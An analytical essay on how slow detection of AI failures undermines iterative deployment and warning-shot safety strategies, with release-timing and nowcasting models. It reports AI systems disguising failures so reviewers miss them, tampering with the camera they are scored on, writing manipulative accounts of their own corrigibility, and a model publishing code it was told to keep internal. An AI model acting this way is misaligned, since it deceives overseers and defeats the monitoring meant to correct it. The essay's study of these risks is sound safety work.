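# Detection lag and AI safety strategies that rely on warning shots and iterative deployment

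## What do iterative deployment and warning shots ask of detection?

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps of growing capability or access, and using what the developer observes at each step to correct the next. OpenAI bases part of its approach to safety on it. A warning shot is a failure serious enough to reveal a danger, but small enough to leave time to act on it. Many people expect warning shots to prompt governments and developers to tighten safeguards before a catastrophe.

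Both strategies require somebody to notice the failure. The detection lag is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act on it recognises it as a failure. When a program crashes in front of its operator, the lag is a second or two. When an AI system does something wrong that looks like ordinary work, the lag can last weeks or months, and its developer may have released the next system in the meantime. The question is whether the two strategies still work with lags that long.

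### Learning from each release

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called that worry misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

The fullest account of the reasoning is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from around March 2025. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, developers could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and could at best rehearse for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they needed. OpenAI later came to expect a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On that view, developers make the next system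 safe by learning from the current one, so deploying systems helps safety.

The argument for iterative deployment depends on lessons carrying over from one system to the next. OpenAI hedged on this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The argument also depends on the lessons arriving in time, which continuity alone doesn't ensure. Continuity means that each step is small, but small steps in quick succession can add up to as much change during one detection lag as a single large jump.

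Iterative deployment is a loop in which a developer releases a model, observes its behaviour, recognises failures, corrects them, and releases the model again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full turn of this loop, in which the company gave a new model limited internal use, saw behaviour that its tests had missed, paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored access. Observing and recognising are separate steps, because a developer can record everything its model does and still not know about a failure until someone reads the relevant lines of the log and understands them, which may be weeks later.

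That iteration took place entirely inside OpenAI. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places it between research and external deployment. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the system acts as people intend) and monitors behaviour closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. Iteration can therefore begin well before a system has customers, and failures can occur and end without the public hearing of them.

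How much a developer can still do about a failure depends on the kind of release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz separated open from closed iterative deployment and thought that a responsible developer could be far more aggressive with the closed kind, because it has better options if something goes wrong. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Even immediate detection would then come too late to undo the release, and the company could at most build its next model differently.

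Monitoring is also harder for long-horizon agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions over hours, days or weeks with little human intervention. With a chatbot, the person who asked the question usually reads the answer, which is a rough form of monitoring. Nobody reads along when an agent works through the night. OpenAI also found that checking such systems' actions one at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved.

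Both developers and society are supposed to learn from iterative deployment. Altman described the strategy as giving society time to contend with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it. He said OpenAI does not mean this to be its only safety strategy, and that he expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure they have solved serious problems well enough before going further. This cooperation overlaps with the second strategy, relying on warning shots, which depends on how people outside the company react.

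### Persuading people outside

A topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that people often use "warning shot," "warning sign" and "fire alarm" interchangeably, but it defines them differently. A warning shot is a global catastrophe that raises concern about future ones and thereby lowers existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. A warning sign is any event that raises concern, whether or not it is a catastrophe. A fire alarm is a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows about it.

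The definition at the head of this section is broader than the forum's and covers two kinds of event. In the strong sense, a warning shot is a harmful event that most people, including those who had dismissed the danger, take as proof of it. The usual example is an AI system that tries to seize power and fails. In the weak sense, a warning shot is any case where a deployed model visibly causes harm of the relevant kind, such as an AI system that keeps a company's books, embezzles money and hides the transfers. A laboratory test that reveals the same deception would not qualify even in the weak sense, because the model has not yet hurt anyone. Opinions differ on how likely either kind is. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives one reason to expect some, which is that a model that expects its developer to retrain it soon might make a clumsy early attempt to seize power.

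The word "visibly" matters for detection because an embezzlement serves as a warning only if someone notices the missing money. People also have to draw the right lesson from it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because where one person sees a warning, another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

An easily patched bug is a success for iterative deployment because the developer found a failure, understood it and fixed it, whether or not anyone else was impressed. The same episode may be worth nothing to someone counting on a warning shot, and a quick, quiet repair may even remove the evidence that would have persuaded people. Conversely, a failure that frightens the whole country is a warning shot even if the developer can't explain it and has not yet learned from it how to build the next system.

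*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that favours halting the push towards more capable general AI, lists what an event needs in order to produce an effective response. It has to be likely to happen, and to happen early enough. It has to be striking, sudden, and surprising to the people it is supposed to convince. They have to blame AI for it and become hostile to further development rather than enthusiastic about, say, AI-based defences. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. A developer trying to fix its own model can do without most of these conditions. It needs the failure to occur, and it needs to find the failure early enough and identify the cause correctly.

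Attribution means establishing which system caused an observed harm and who was running it. Iterative deployment depends on getting this right, since an engineer who blames the wrong component will repair the wrong component. For warning shots, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that the public's perception that AI was responsible matters more than whether it was. The same essay describes how attribution could fail if someone used a commercial AI model to help design a pathogen. The provider could in principle search its records for the conversation afterwards, but it would probably have kept the conversation only if its safeguards had classed it as dangerous. Safeguards too weak to stop the misuse may well have been too weak to flag it, in which case the evidence would be lost.

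Whether warning shots that people do see and attribute correctly change many minds is a separate dispute, and the essay's own answer is pessimistic.

### From onset to disclosure

The time it takes to find a problem can be measured in several ways, and an invented case helps to keep them apart. A water company hands its billing to an AI agent. After a software update, the agent starts charging the late fee twice to late payers who have moved house in the middle of the month. It overcharges about forty of the company's sixty thousand customers by a few pounds each.

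| Stage | What happens at the water company | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Onset: the failure begins | The agent sends out the first double fee | 0 |
| First signal: some trace of it reaches a person or a monitor | A customer complains; a clerk refunds her and closes the ticket | 9 |
| Recognition: someone able to act sees that it is a failure | The head of billing, going through the quarter's accounts, finds thirty more cases | 47 |
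| Attribution: someone establishes what caused it | Engineers rule out the payment processor and trace the fees to the agent's update | 50 |
| Correction: the failure stops | The company rolls back the update | 52 |
| Disclosure: the people affected, the authorities or the public learn of it | The company writes to the customers | 75 |

The detection lag here is 47 days. The correction time, from recognition until someone has stopped or fixed the failure, is 5 days. The disclosure lag, from recognition until the company tells the people affected, the authorities or the public, is 28 days. This was also a silent failure, meaning one that triggers no alert and people find only by audit, manual review or complaint.

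Thirty-eight of the 47 days came after the first signal. The clerk had the evidence on day 9, but she saw one annoyed customer and one wrong bill, and she had no reason to suspect the agent and no authority to stop it. A more sensitive alarm would have done little to shorten that delay if its alerts had also gone to her. It would have helped to have someone whose job was to check whether similar complaints had a common cause. This is why the definition of detection lag includes "someone able to act on it". It is also why the date of the first signal is a poor guide to when anyone knew, though it tends to look damning in hindsight.

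Real cases don't always follow this order. A careful company might switch the agent off on day 47 and look for the cause afterwards, so that correction comes before attribution. A newspaper might find the double fees first, so that the public learns of them before the company does. Correction also stops a failure without necessarily undoing its effects. For example, an OpenAI model published code that the company had told it to share only internally. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method and built on it.

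### When the next system comes first

Suppose that on day 30 of the invented case, the supplier of the billing agent checks its records, finds a month without a reported fault, and lets the agent issue refunds and change tariffs by itself. The supplier has followed the loop, and nobody has been reckless. The records show no fault because the failure that would have been a reason to wait won't be recognized for another seventeen days.

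The objection is that a plan to correct failures before stronger systems arrive fails if those systems arrive first. Iterative deployment requires the detection lag and correction time together to be shorter than the wait for the next substantially stronger system. With a warning shot, outsiders also have to find out, so the disclosure lag and the time a government takes to act count too. The water company had fixed its problem by day 52, but a regulator that relied on the company's letters would only have started responding on day 75.

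Others have made versions of this complaint. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment at the margin in early 2025, but he pointed out that AI was improving exponentially and that a developer which waits to observe the impacts before responding will inevitably respond too late. He thought the strategy works well only if the developer also uses it to decide when to stop. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, worried that the company's 2025 statement tipped the burden of proof towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A long detection lag makes that standard much worse, because when the developer decides whether to release a model, the incontrovertible evidence may exist only in logs that nobody has read.

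David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model launches before resigning, wrote in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*). He asked for the layers of redundancy that protect nuclear plants and busy airports. His description of iterative deployment seems right, since a process that learns from failures in use has to have some. A defender would reply that small early failures are necessary to avoid large late ones. That reply is reasonable as long as the failures are in fact small and someone finds them early, and we need evidence to know how often that happens.

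OpenAI's own answer, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reported it, was that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This does meet the objection on its own terms, because a pause lengthens the wait for the next system. But a company pauses when it knows that it has a reason to, and on day 30 the supplier of the billing agent knew of none. (Some problems may never show up in trial and error at all, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued, and then no pause would be long enough.)

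OpenAI has since proposed shifting the burden to developers. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If that finding holds up, detection lags may lengthen just as the systems become more dangerous. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. This matters for the objection because the next stronger system need not come from the company still looking for faults in its last one. InfoCom also relayed OpenAI's complaint that it had paused training of its most capable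 models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

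## Why might trial and error fail to reveal a problem?

The water company recognised its double fees after 47 days, but other problems might stay hidden however long a developer waits, or come to light only when nobody can undo the damage. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes several ways this could happen, and people were still responding to it three years later.

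Engineers in most fields rely on trial and correction. Wentworth reasons that if this process can handle AI alignment, humanity probably survives. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are then mostly worlds in which the process fails, so he concludes that anyone hoping to lower the risk should concentrate on those. This argument doesn't show how likely the process is to fail, and Wentworth relies on examples for that.

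Wentworth's readers already knew two ways trial and error could fail. AI capabilities might jump so abruptly that developers have to get the first system beyond the jump right without practice, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. He considered neither the most robust route to failure, and his own examples involve no sudden jump or deliberate deception.

### Problems that training hides

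An executive at a software company wants fewer bugs, so she pays her developers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on her dashboard. They soon stop writing code that reports errors. The program fails as often as before without reporting it, and the product slowly gets worse even though the dashboard shows fewer errors.

Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. But people consistently overlook certain mistakes, so training favours those mistakes over ones they would catch. This can happen even if the model has no intention of hiding anything and isn't very capable. Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knew of no other alignment method that makes problems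 harder to see.

Suppose a model fails on 100 of every 10,000 tasks, and reviewers catch 60 of those failures and miss 40. The developer trains the model on the reviewers' verdicts, and afterwards they catch only 3. The training fixed 30 of the 60 failures they used to catch and changed another 27 into forms they don't recognise. The model therefore still fails on 70 tasks (3 caught, 27 disguised, and 40 missed all along). The observed failure rate has fallen by 95 per cent, but the true rate has fallen by only 30 per cent. Reviewers now catch about one failure in 23, down from six in ten.

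The training did improve the model in this example, but the developer can't tell from the observed failure rate how much of the drop came from the model failing less often and how much from its failures becoming harder to detect. To find out, the developer would need a second check that played no part in the training, such as an audit by different people looking for different things. It will be tempted to skip the audit because 3 failures in 10,000 tasks looks like success. Customers add to that temptation because they complain only about the failures they can see.

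Humanity has survived even though companies often reward concealment. Wentworth wrote that large organisations hide problems at every level and outsiders usually learn of them after a disaster, but that it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century capabilities. His answer concedes that people can live with hidden failures as long as each one is small. The danger of concealment therefore depends on how much damage a system can do before anyone finds out, which grows with the system's abilities and the authority its operators give it.

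### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

Trial and error also fails when the trials don't test for the problem. In Wentworth's next example, a man asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, and he puts the plans online, unaware that someone could easily turn it into a bomb. He would have learned this if he had asked the model, but he never thought to, and no amount of testing how well the generator produced power would have prompted him to ask.

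Wentworth doubts that having an AI suggest the questions would be enough. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy has discovered gunpowder. The lord watches the enemy's technologist run water through a dung heap and mix the residue with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and to test the claim he would have to mix explosives at home on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. Consulting human experts raises the same problem, because people outside a field are bad at telling its good practitioners from its bad ones.

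The essay's historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and its effects on the general public took a long time to appear. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades at large scale to find them, and the world in effect ran that test by using the petrol. Wentworth cites no sources for this history, and the example is weaker than he needs because people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, so somebody could have asked the right question at the start. It still illustrates slow feedback, as well as a kind of harm that is easy to miss, since an additive that makes a whole population slightly more stupid or aggressive attracts less attention than one that visibly kills people.

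### Goals that are hard to measure

Wentworth takes his last argument from *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that trial and error works well for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method can't help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no short-term result would show whether he chose well. Police can also learn by trial and error how to reduce the number of reported crimes, but one effective way is to discourage people from reporting them.

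Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing when a measure no longer served its purpose and choosing a better one. As AI systems that pursue such measures run more of the economy, this would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would leave it to trial and error as well. He thought there might never be a definite point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Society would then lose control without any one striking event that could serve as a warning shot.

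Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened. In the comments on the essay, he said his median outcome was that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Human institutions also pursue what they can measure, yet people often manage to pursue goals that nobody can measure. AI systems may learn to do the same, but nobody could use a score to show that they had.

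### Which delays can better sensors cure?

In each of these examples somebody fails to see a problem, but the reasons and remedies differ. Wentworth groups his cases by how the trial-and-error loop breaks, while the table below groups them by why nobody has recognised the problem, because that determines whether better sensors would help.

| Why nobody has recognised the problem | Example | Would better sensors help? |
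|---|---|---|
| The harm has not happened yet | The fusion generator before anyone builds a bomb from it | No. Somebody has to predict the harm or provoke it in a test |
| The harm has happened, but no measurement shows it | Software that fails without an error message | Yes, if the failure leaves a trace that a sensor can pick up |
| A measurement shows it, but nobody understands what it means | The clerk at the water company who refunded one customer | Very little. Somebody has to know enough to interpret the evidence |

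One problem can pass through all three conditions. In its first years, leaded petrol poisoned some of the workers who made the additive but did little harm to the general public. Later it harmed many people, but no instrument linked children's difficulties at school to traffic. Once researchers had the numbers, they still had to work out the cause. Strictly speaking, the detection lag begins only when the failure does, so it excludes the years before a harm develops. But a developer deciding whether to release the next system sees the same clean record whether the harm has yet to develop or has gone undetected.

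Christiano's example of a measurement that nobody understands was video footage. He thought developers could probably build AI systems that choose actions leading to footage people find acceptable, and that such systems really would avoid killing anyone. But he wrote that by the time things had gone badly wrong, the footage would still look fine, and people would have to grasp facts too complicated for them to see the problem. Adding cameras would not help, because their footage would look fine too.

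Sensors are also vulnerable to tampering if the AI system can reach them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, pointed out in reply to Christiano that a system scored on video could also earn its score by controlling the camera. Christiano thought most paths to controlling the camera would include intermediate stages with hints of tampering that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected that protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

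### When every measurement looks normal

For harm that no measurement shows, there is now a formal definition. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, starts from the set 𝓜 of measurements *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ that an operator has running, which might include error rates, accuracy scores and customer ratings. For each measurement *M*ᵢ there is a distribution *D*ᵢ of the values it gives when the system is working properly. If *s* is the system's current state, then

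δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 1 if *M*ᵢ(*s*) ∉ *D*ᵢ for at least one *M*ᵢ in 𝓜

δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0 otherwise

δ is 1 when at least one measurement looks abnormal and 0 when they all look normal. Evaluation blindness means the system is failing while δ is 0. Bajaj cites a case in which the variety of a system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5 over five rounds of evaluation, but its accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 and so did not reveal the drop.

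If the operator never changes the measurements, a problem they miss is never detected. In practice, somebody adds a new monitor or reads through the outputs, or the harm spreads until it shows up somewhere the operator wasn't monitoring.

Bajaj then distinguishes two kinds of blindness, using a larger set 𝓜\* that contains every measurement the operator could construct from the system's signals. Blindness is *incidental* if δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0 but δ(*s*, 𝓜\*) = 1, meaning that a known monitor would have caught the failure but nobody had installed it. A company that never set up a filter for personal data in its chatbot's answers is blind in this way, as was anyone who tracked accuracy but not variety. Blindness is *structural* if δ(*s*, 𝓜\*) = 0, meaning that no available signal would show the failure. The operator then needs a new kind of evidence, such as careful human judgements of quality that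 the system's own records don't contain.

Operators can fix incidental blindness with money and diligence. Bajaj, who classed about half of a set of public incidents as silent, judged most of the deployment failures in three of the paper's six classes to be incidental. If that is right, it is encouraging. But incidental blindness is hard to distinguish from structural blindness, as one of Bajaj's cases shows. One line of code in a widely used open-source library for training language models mistakenly replaced a separate ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) with an average over the whole text. The usual training curves looked healthy and test scores were plausible. Somebody found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj calls this blindness structural, arguing that no training-time measurement could have revealed the error without that outside comparison.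 Yet Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to catch it, and the faulty code had to compute those ratios before it could average them. On that reading, the blindness was incidental, because the ratios were available during training and nobody had thought to check them.

Whether a failure counts as structural depends partly on what people think to measure. Even an abnormal reading doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognize the problem. Bajaj's list of operational failures includes alerts that go to the wrong team, in which case δ is 1 but the detection lag keeps growing.

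### Can careful developers find the problems anyway?

Critics of Wentworth's essay have objected that it divides worlds into those where the loop works and those where it fails, when the loop can work to varying degrees. In the invented example above, training cured 30 failures and disguised 27. If survival requires the loop to work above some threshold, a method that cures more failures than it hides could get developers past it, and a method that makes failures visible sooner certainly could. Wentworth replied that ordinary business already involves a lot of iteration, because customers report faults and engineers fix them. He thought it very unlikely that this would fall so slightly short that a little more iteration would be enough. His reply rests on a guess about how hard alignment is, which nobody has measured. The critics' view seems better for thinking about detection, since a lag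 can be long or short and each week a developer takes off it has some value.

Another reply is that people can make hidden problems visible. Wentworth agrees that this is one of the main ways forward, and values interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) for that reason. People disagree about how far this approach can go. Max Harms took the more hopeful side in his October 2025 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, where he considers whether careful iteration could produce a corrigible AI (roughly, one that lets people correct it and shut it down).

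Harms finds that each of the ways Wentworth describes for trial and error to fail could still happen in a scenario with many safeguards. He imagines Yunna, an AI comparable to a thousand very clever people working at high speed. It starts out mostly corrigible, with flaws its makers don't know about. Yunna reasons in text that people can read, specialists study its internal workings, and security staff set traps to see whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. Harms also assumes away politics and competition with other developers. Yunna might still, for example, learn to write reassuring accounts of its own corrigibility that manipulate the readers, without any thought of deceiving them ever appearing in its text.

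Even so, Harms didn't see why the project had to fail. He sorted the dangers into three groups and guessed a 25 per cent chance of doom from a jump in capabilities, 50 per cent from deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility is. He described this as thinking out loud. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is low given such favourable assumptions, and real developers, unlike this project, have competitors.

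Wentworth replied that training on outputs can only reward a model for sounding as though it has searched its own mind for flaws, whether or not it has. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a teacher can't see understanding directly, but each harder test a pupil passes with the teacher out of the room is some evidence of it. Wentworth thought this reasoning mostly fails in practice, because people who use something easy to measure as a proxy for something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related. He made an exception for markets where enough customers can recognise a bad product.

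This argument is too pessimistic as a general rule. Doctors can rely on blood tests, though they are indirect, because researchers tried them on patients whose diagnosis they already knew. AI developers can similarly build a flaw into a test model and see whether their monitors find it, and how soon. This shows them what their monitors miss, at least for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to build in. It would not help with a problem nobody had thought of, as in the fusion generator example.

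Christiano defended such experiments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI. Both believed that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, roughly the first time a misaligned system would be powerful enough to take over. But Christiano thought developers could still learn from earlier failures. He argued that researchers can experiment on small-scale models of alignment failures, and can study how an AI might fake good behaviour long before any AI could do so disastrously. Unless they solve that problem, they won't notice the others and will probably fail anyway, but solving it would let them study the rest.

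Christiano, however, agreed with the pessimists that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it until too late. Somebody has to choose to run the experiments that could reveal a hidden problem, even while the product is selling well and its records show no problems. Christiano thought this made alignment vastly harder as an institutional problem, though not so much harder as a scientific one.

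## What does a delay in detection do to a step-by-step release plan?

Even a developer that chooses to look for hidden problems will find some of them late. How much this matters depends on how long the delay is compared with the time between releases, and a small model can make that comparison exact. The model is only an illustration. It uses real release dates, but several of its other numbers are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

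Let *L* be the detection lag, *R* the correction time, *T* the interval between releases and *d* the time in which AI capability doubles, all in days. If a failure begins on day 0, someone recognises it on day *L* and the developer has fixed it by day *L* + *R*. A developer that releases a system every *T* days will in the meantime make, on average,

(*L* + *R*) / *T*

releases. If the failure lasts 100 days and releases come every 40 days, the result is 2.5, which means two or three releases depending on when in the cycle the failure begins. Keeping this number below 1 is not enough, because even at 0.5, a new system arrives before the fix for half of all failures that begin at random moments.

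Over the same period, capability grows by a factor of

2^((*L* + *R*)/*d*)

This formula applies only if capability is measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete. It doesn't contain *T*, so taking steps half as large and twice as often doesn't change how much capability grows before the fix.

### GPT-5.5 and its successors

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Mint's *GPT-5.5 launched*. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 under 9 July and GPT-6 Astra under 3 September. The releases came 77 and 56 days apart, an average of 66.5 days.

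*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and its date in public incident databases. This gap is only a stand-in for detection lag, because the date in a database may not be the day when someone able to act recognised the failure. If a failure had begun on the day GPT-5.5 came out and had taken 117 days to detect, OpenAI would have recognised it on 18 August, 40 days after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and 16 days before the release of Astra.

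Whether Astra shipped with the same fault would then depend on the correction time. If *R* was 14 days, OpenAI would have finished the repair on 1 September, two days before the launch. If it was a month, OpenAI would have had to postpone Astra or release it with the fault. The formula gives 131 / 66.5, or about 2 releases before the fix, but only one occurred in this example. The difference is due to chance, since a failure that began three days later and lasted just as long would also have continued past Astra's launch.

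How much capability grows depends heavily on its doubling time, *d*, which nobody knows. In 131 days, capability grows by a factor of 2.1 if *d* is 120 days, 2.7 if it is 90 days, and 1.5 if it is 240 days. These figures describe the best systems in existence, including those a developer so far uses only internally. The public would have had GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 77 days newer than GPT-5.5 and, with a doubling time of 120 days, about 1.6 times as capable.

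The release dates are approximate. The launch on 9 July ended a staggered rollout, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*, so some customers already had the model and its failures could have begun before that date. Which launches should count is also debatable. After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and another Sol on 17 November. A failure that began with GPT-6 Astra and stayed unseen for 117 days would have surfaced on 29 December, after four further launches.

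Only one of those four brought a new top model, so anyone worried about stronger systems arriving too soon should count one, while anyone worried about the fault spreading may have to count all four. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes training those two models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", and similar training may produce similar faults. Frequent launches also make it harder for engineers to work out which version introduced the problem. At the launch of GPT-5.5, Greg Brockman remarked that with so many releases "it's probably going to be hard to distinguish one from another", as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Says New Model Adept At Making AI Better*. He was talking about the pace of the industry, but engineers tracing a fault have the same difficulty.

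The interval *T* is also partly a choice. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This helped stretch the wait between Astra models to 75 days. OpenAI could hold the model back because it had recognised the problem before release.

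### Harm while the failure lasts

A failure that harms people at a steady rate does twice as much damage if it lasts twice as long. If more people use the system every week, a long delay costs much more than that. Suppose that use doubles every *g* days and that the failure does an amount *h* of harm on its first day. On day *t* it does *h* × 2^(*t*/*g*), and adding up all the days until the fix gives a total of

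*H* = *h* × (*g* / ln 2) × (2^((*L* + *R*)/*g*) − 1)

If use doubles every 60 days and a fix comes after 131 days, the total harm is 307 times the first day's harm, compared with 131 times if use stays level. A delay twice as long would make the total 5.5 times as large, because most of the harm comes at the end, when the most people are using the system. In the 131-day case, the last 30 days account for 38 per cent of the total.

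Use can't keep doubling every 60 days just by adding users. OpenAI says almost a billion people use ChatGPT every week, Hindustan Times reported, and three more doublings would bring that close to the world's population within six months. After that, growth at this rate would have to come from people handing over more of their work, which agents are designed to let them do.

### How many failures are hidden at any moment?

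So far the model has followed one failure, but a developer with many customers will have several at once. Suppose that one begins every four days. Over 1,000 days, that makes 250 failures. If each stays unseen for 169 days on average, together they contribute 250 × 169 = 42,250 days of being unseen, and spreading those over the 1,000 days gives about 42 hidden failures at any moment. This is Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

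hidden failures = failures that begin per day × mean detection lag

The law holds for any distribution of lags, as long as the rate and the typical lag stay constant over time. It uses the mean lag, which can be much longer than the median. The 169-day figure assumes that lags follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a hidden failure has the same chance of being found on each day that it remains hidden. The mean of an exponential distribution is its median divided by ln 2, so a median of 117 days gives a mean of 117 / 0.693, or about 169 days.

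In this steady state, the developer finds failures as fast as they begin, one every four days. A competitor with equally faulty products and a mean lag of 10 days would also find one every four days, but would have only two or three hidden failures instead of 42. We therefore can't infer how many failures a company has yet to find from the number it finds each month.

### The missing recent failures

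People judging how well the latest model is doing will look at the known failures that have begun since its release. That count is too low because failures with long detection lags have not been found yet. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Epidemiologists face this problem in every outbreak. Doctors usually learn that someone caught a disease only when symptoms appear, so ten days into an outbreak, every patient they know of fell ill within ten days of infection. People with longer incubation periods are missing from the data. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns that ignoring this makes the average delay look shorter than it is. The distortion is worst while an epidemic is growing, because a larger share of the infections is then recent.

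The size of the undercount is easy to work out for the 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. With exponential lags and a median of 117 days, the chance that somebody has found a failure *a* days after it began is

1 − 2^(−*a*/117)

That is 28 per cent for a failure that began on the first of the 56 days and close to zero for one that began yesterday. If failures begin at a steady rate, then at the end of the interval their ages are spread evenly between 0 and 56 days. Averaging the chance over those ages gives

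share found = 1 − (117 / (56 × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−56/117)) = 1 − 3.014 × 0.282 ≈ 0.15

The same calculation for other intervals gives:

| Days since the release | Share of the failures begun since then that somebody has found |
|---|---|
| 28 | 8% |
| 56 | 15% |
| 117 | 28% |
| 365 | 59% |

The share after 117 days is not one half, even though half of all failures surface within 117 days, because most of the failures that began during that period have had less time than that to surface.

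If one failure begins every four days, 14 begin in the 56-day interval, and the developer knows of two of them when it releases the next model. In steady state it finds about 14 failures during the interval, but the other 12 began before it, so most of what the developer has recently learned is about older systems. The two new failures also make its monitoring look faster than it is. Failures that begin and are found within the interval take 18 days to find on average, so a developer that estimated its typical lag from them would get 18 days, when the true mean is 169.

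Part of the remedy is to know when a failure began without waiting for someone to discover it. Charniga and colleagues distinguish right truncation from right censoring, in which the observer knows that a case has begun but has not followed it long enough to see it end. A developer that plants a flaw in a test model knows when the flaw began, so if nobody has found it after 30 days, the developer can record a censored lag of more than 30 days. A natural failure that had gone undetected for as long would not appear in the data at all. Standard statistical methods can handle censored lags without much trouble, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

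Another remedy is to estimate the cases that have not been reported yet. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, and *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) explains it with a "reporting triangle". This is a table with one row for each day cases occurred and one column for each day of reporting delay. The rows for days long ago are complete and yesterday's row is nearly empty, so the filled cells form a triangle. Nowcasting estimates the empty cells from the pattern in the older rows.

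Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, did this for cyber attacks, using

corrected count = reported count / *F*(*a*)

where *F*(*a*) is the share of incidents that become public within *a* days. In the 56-day example, a developer would divide its two failures by 0.15 and get 13, close to the true 14. In the cyber data, the reported counts showed attacks declining in the most recent months, and after the correction they were rising. An insurer that trusted the raw counts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the direction of the trend, let alone the level.

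The correction depends on an accurate estimate of *F*. When Sangari and Dallal compared their forecasts with the incidents that had surfaced a year later, some forecasts were too low and others too high. The delays had changed, with the mean of the shorter ones rising from less than 60 days in early 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018. Delays could easily lengthen for AI developers too if their systems become harder to monitor, and they would then be correcting recent incident counts with an outdated estimate of the lag.

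### What does a quiet period show?

If the developer has found no new failures since the release, the correction doesn't help, because zero divided by 0.15 is still zero. The developer has to ask how likely it would have been to find none if something were wrong.

Consider a single serious fault that either was or was not in the model on the day of its release. If it was there, the chance that nobody has noticed after 56 days is 2^(−56/117), or 72 per cent. If it was not, silence is certain. A developer that began with even odds should therefore now put the probability of a fault at

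0.72 / (0.72 + 1) ≈ 42 per cent

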